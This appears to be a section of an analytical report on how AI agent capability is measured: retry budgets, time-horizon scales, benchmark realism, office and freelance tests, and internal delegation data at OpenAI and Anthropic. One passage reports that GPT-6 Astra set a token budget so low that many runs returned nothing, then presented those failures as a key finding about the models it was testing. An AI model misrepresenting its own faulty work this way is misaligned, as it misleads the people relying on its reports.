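A larger budget can make an old model look like a better one. Suppose an agent passes each of the 20 stages 90% of the time. If the harness detects every failure and allows one retry with the same chance of success, the pass rate per stage rises to 99%, and full completion rises from 12% to 82%. The agent would need only about 10% more attempts per stage on average. If evaluators introduced the retry at the same time as a new model, the whole gain would appear on the chart as an improvement in the model.

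Real failures are harder to detect and often recur, so the effect is usually smaller. It can still be large, as in the *Odysseys* web tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 had solved far more tasks by its 200th action than by its 100th.

The same problem affects long-run trends. Epoch AI notes that developers began using more computing power per answer, more reinforcement learning, and written reasoning within the same few months, so the data can't show how much each contributed to the acceleration. METR limits the tokens and time for each run and checks whether the model had enough tokens. The check keeps a tight limit from hiding a model's ability, but it doesn't hold spending constant between models.

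Evaluators can separate the two effects by running old and new models at several budgets and plotting success against cost. If an old model stops early or loses track of the work no matter how large its budget, the new model's ability to use a large budget is real progress, and a comparison at a single small budget would miss it.

### Do capability scales have equal units?

Even with fixed tasks and budgets, it may be impossible to say how much better one agent is than another. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that claims about the speed of progress require a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius work this way for temperature. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis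 thinks every measure of AI capability can similarly put models roughly in order, but the distances between them depend on the measure.

Time horizons are Lewis's clearest example of how apparent progress depends on the scale used. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours 20 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours. If capability were proportional to hours, the step between these two models, released less than three months apart, would be larger than all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the step is only 1.2, compared with about 6.5 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The data don't show which measure is right. According to Lewis, the exponential curve of time horizons and the nearly straight line of the Epoch Capabilities Index show essentially the same progress on different scales.

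The index infers ability from many benchmarks, but its distances still depend on the choice of curve. Its formula converts success rates into distances with a logistic curve, much as the Rasch model does. Other curves can fit the results equally well and would give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor issue, since the overall picture would look much the same.

Lewis is more concerned that designers choose benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If real progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability, models would still climb from low scores to high ones on each benchmark, and the index could keep rising steadily. The statistical model can detect this only by assuming that the success curve has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from being shifted or stretched, and Lewis doubts that assumption. He also suggests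 that the acceleration in both the index and the time horizon around 2024 may come from a shared flaw in measurement, in which case their agreement is weak confirmation.

Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which supports Lewis because it means equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. Doublings of human time are a reasonable unit outside that stretch, but only if one accepts the logistic curve used to measure difficulty.

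Many useful claims about progress don't need a unit of capability. A company that wants to know when agents will be able to do software tasks that take a person a week can use the trend in hours of human work, as long as the trend keeps predicting later results. Those hours have a meaning outside the statistical model, unlike points on an index. Comparisons in calendar time also stay the same under any change of scale that keeps the models in the same order. If one developer's model matches another's score eight months later, the lag is eight months whether the chart uses hours, doublings or index points.

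This reply supports forecasts about particular kinds of task, but not the claim that AI in general is improving exponentially. The same results show exponential growth when measured in hours and linear growth when measured in doublings. The 20-stage chain has the same ambiguity, even though its single underlying quantity, p, is known exactly. Halving the error rate looks like slowing, steady or accelerating progress depending on the score, so evaluators should choose the score based on what they want to predict.

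## Do the results carry over to real work?

Both long-sequence and standalone-task benchmarks leave out much of what makes jobs difficult, and agents generally do worse when researchers add those difficulties back. Results on real work have also improved quickly, but researchers count successes and human hours differently there than in benchmarks, so the size of the gap between benchmark performance and real work is uncertain.

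### What benchmark tasks leave out

Four things are usually missing:

- Prior context. Employees draw on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR designs its tasks so that a newcomer can do them.
- Unclear goals. A benchmark task specifies what counts as success, while an employee may first have to work out what a manager wants.
- Other people. Most tasks don't require the agent to coordinate or compete with anyone.
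- Quality that a test can't check. Code for the library's search page could pass every test and still be so badly organized that nobody else can maintain it.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes further differences that Kwa and colleagues acknowledged in METR's first study. The study's tasks seldom limit resources or punish a single mistake, and the environment usually changes only when the agent acts.

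Some benchmarks include more of the conditions of real work. Fan and colleagues limit the agent's money during a year of trading, Xu and colleagues simulate the agent's co-workers, and *OSWorld 2.0* changes some tasks midway. The last two use standalone tasks, so a benchmark can become more realistic without chaining tasks together. But all three rely mainly on automatic grading, which limits the kinds of quality they can measure.

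Kwa and colleagues also scored their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness". Witkin points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half, and argues that this should have been the study's main result. The figure is a poor guide to current agents because it covers only models released by March 2025. Messy tasks may also have been longer, so messiness may explain only part of the low score.

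### When graders judge the whole result

METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it. Work that passes an automatic grader therefore isn't always usable as it is.

Epoch AI applied a stricter standard to tasks from its own office. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models on the same requirements as human employees. A score of 100% would mean that the model could take over the task. In the October round, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

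That is partial credit, and Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised all of those tasks if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

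In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, all fell short of the employee standard. But Epoch AI had already removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If evaluators drop tasks once a model can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look unready. The test is more useful for showing what agents still get wrong than for measuring how much of the office's work they can do.

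### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

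According to a reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article, the index contains 240 projects in 23 fields. The margin of error on 41.3% is therefore about six percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise. A better harness or a larger budget may account for some of it. The same comment reports that in 45.6% of the early failures, the work was below a professional standard, and in another 35.7% it was incomplete or malformed.

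Fable 5.2 matched professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects but did not meet the employee standard at Epoch AI. One likely reason is that a freelancer, like the model, starts with little context, so the client has to put the necessary information into the brief. An employee's work depends more on knowing how the organization operates and what its staff consider good work.

### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

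OpenAI has estimated how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them, counting only success without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
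| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Nobody timed people doing these tasks. In a September report with the same main title, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and measured difficulty by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison. If it still leaves out uncertain outcomes, and there are 25 of them for every 100 clear ones, the true October success rate for the shorter tasks could be from 37% to 57%.

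Success also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI estimated that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for running and serving models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from a fifth of the tasks to half, average success would rise from 36% to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

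OpenAI therefore cautions that the figures don't isolate changes in capability, because researchers may have changed what they delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) also notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise.

The bias could also go the other way, because people may give agents harder work as they come to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share who requested at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Grouping tasks by estimated time removes some of this effect, but the tasks within each group can still get harder. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI could save a sample of the tasks from March and give them to the October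 agents.

A success rate on delegated tasks also doesn't show how much of their work people delegate. Anthropic addresses that question with an internal estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As The Rundown AI explains, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%.

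### Naam's case against the extrapolations

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such internal data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares task lengths at 80% success, using figures from OpenAI and from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. METR's chart doesn't reliably cover the newest models, so he estimates their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He also compares the internal data with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly.

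| Source of the longer horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate matched to the company's model | 33 | 41 |
| Estimate for the leading models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |

The 26.7-hour estimate and its multiples imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. He says the gap exists largely because benchmarks tend to use clear-cut tasks that a program can grade.

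His argument applies more to people who extrapolate METR's chart than to METR itself. METR warns that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean an agent can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

### How large is the gap?

Naam's largest ratios compare internal data with estimates rather than measured horizons. METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 in February was a little over an hour, only five or six times the 12 minutes implied for OpenAI. That comparison is too generous to defenders of the benchmarks in one respect, because it sets an older model against newer ones. Still, the choice of estimate matters a great deal, since using the leading models instead of the matched model makes the gap about four times as large.

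The choice of success rate matters too. Fitting METR's curve to the two groups of OpenAI tasks, with each group placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

By this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they are far below two hours, the minimum in the data. Even at 50%, GPT-6 Astra's horizon on METR's November tasks, about a work week, is 18 times as long as the October figure.

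Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap, an objection Naam lists in his addendum. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist, or forget to give it access to the data it needs. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of the October tasks were impossible at every length, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 34 minutes instead of 16. If half were impossible, it would be about four and a half hours, or 16 times the original horizon. Impossible tasks could therefore matter a lot, but they probably don't explain the whole 33-fold gap.

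Human hours may also mean different things in the two sets of data, since METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. Some of that time goes to getting started. Witkin notes that people recorded doing METR tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, its 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes would correspond to between 11 and 40 contractor hours. At 40 hours, the gap at 50% would disappear. But the conversion is unreliable because the 5-to-18 range comes from only a few tasks.

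Naam's addendum lists two other objections: the index may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons, and Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the leading models, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each company's model with an estimate for that same model.

Naam is probably right that the extrapolated horizons overstate how long a task people can safely delegate. His ratios are much less certain, because differences in success rates, human hours and the choice of tasks could each change them severalfold. His claim of slow progress is also weaker at 50% success, and the Remote Labor Index shows that progress on some paid work has been fast.

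### Do sequences predict work better?

OpenAI's data, Epoch AI's office test and the Remote Labor Index don show whether sequences or standalone tasks are the better guide to real work. To find out, researchers would need to test many agents on the same tasks in both designs, then see which scores better predicted the agents' success in a workplace.

Froger and colleagues' training experiment is indirect evidence for testing agents on sequences, because the versions of the model it compared differed far more in long sessions than on separate tasks. But people often step in during real work. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months involved at least one intervention. A researcher who corrects a faulty step before the agent continues does much the same as an evaluator who restores correct code before the next task.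 An uninterrupted sequence may therefore exaggerate the damage that early mistakes do in supervised work, while separate tasks may hide the damage they do when an agent works overnight without supervision.

Chaining tasks also wouldn't reveal every weakness. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about the token budget was a failure of judgment within one task, and an automatic grader could miss it whether or not the tasks were chained. METR's judgment tasks test this kind of judgment more directly, and Kinniment and colleagues found weaker results on them.

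Companies could begin to compare the two designs using records they already have. They could separate delegated tasks where an agent built on its own unchecked work from those where it started from code a person had reviewed, and see which benchmark better predicted success in each group. Researchers probably let agents continue when the earlier work looks good, so a fair test would randomly assign some tasks to each group.
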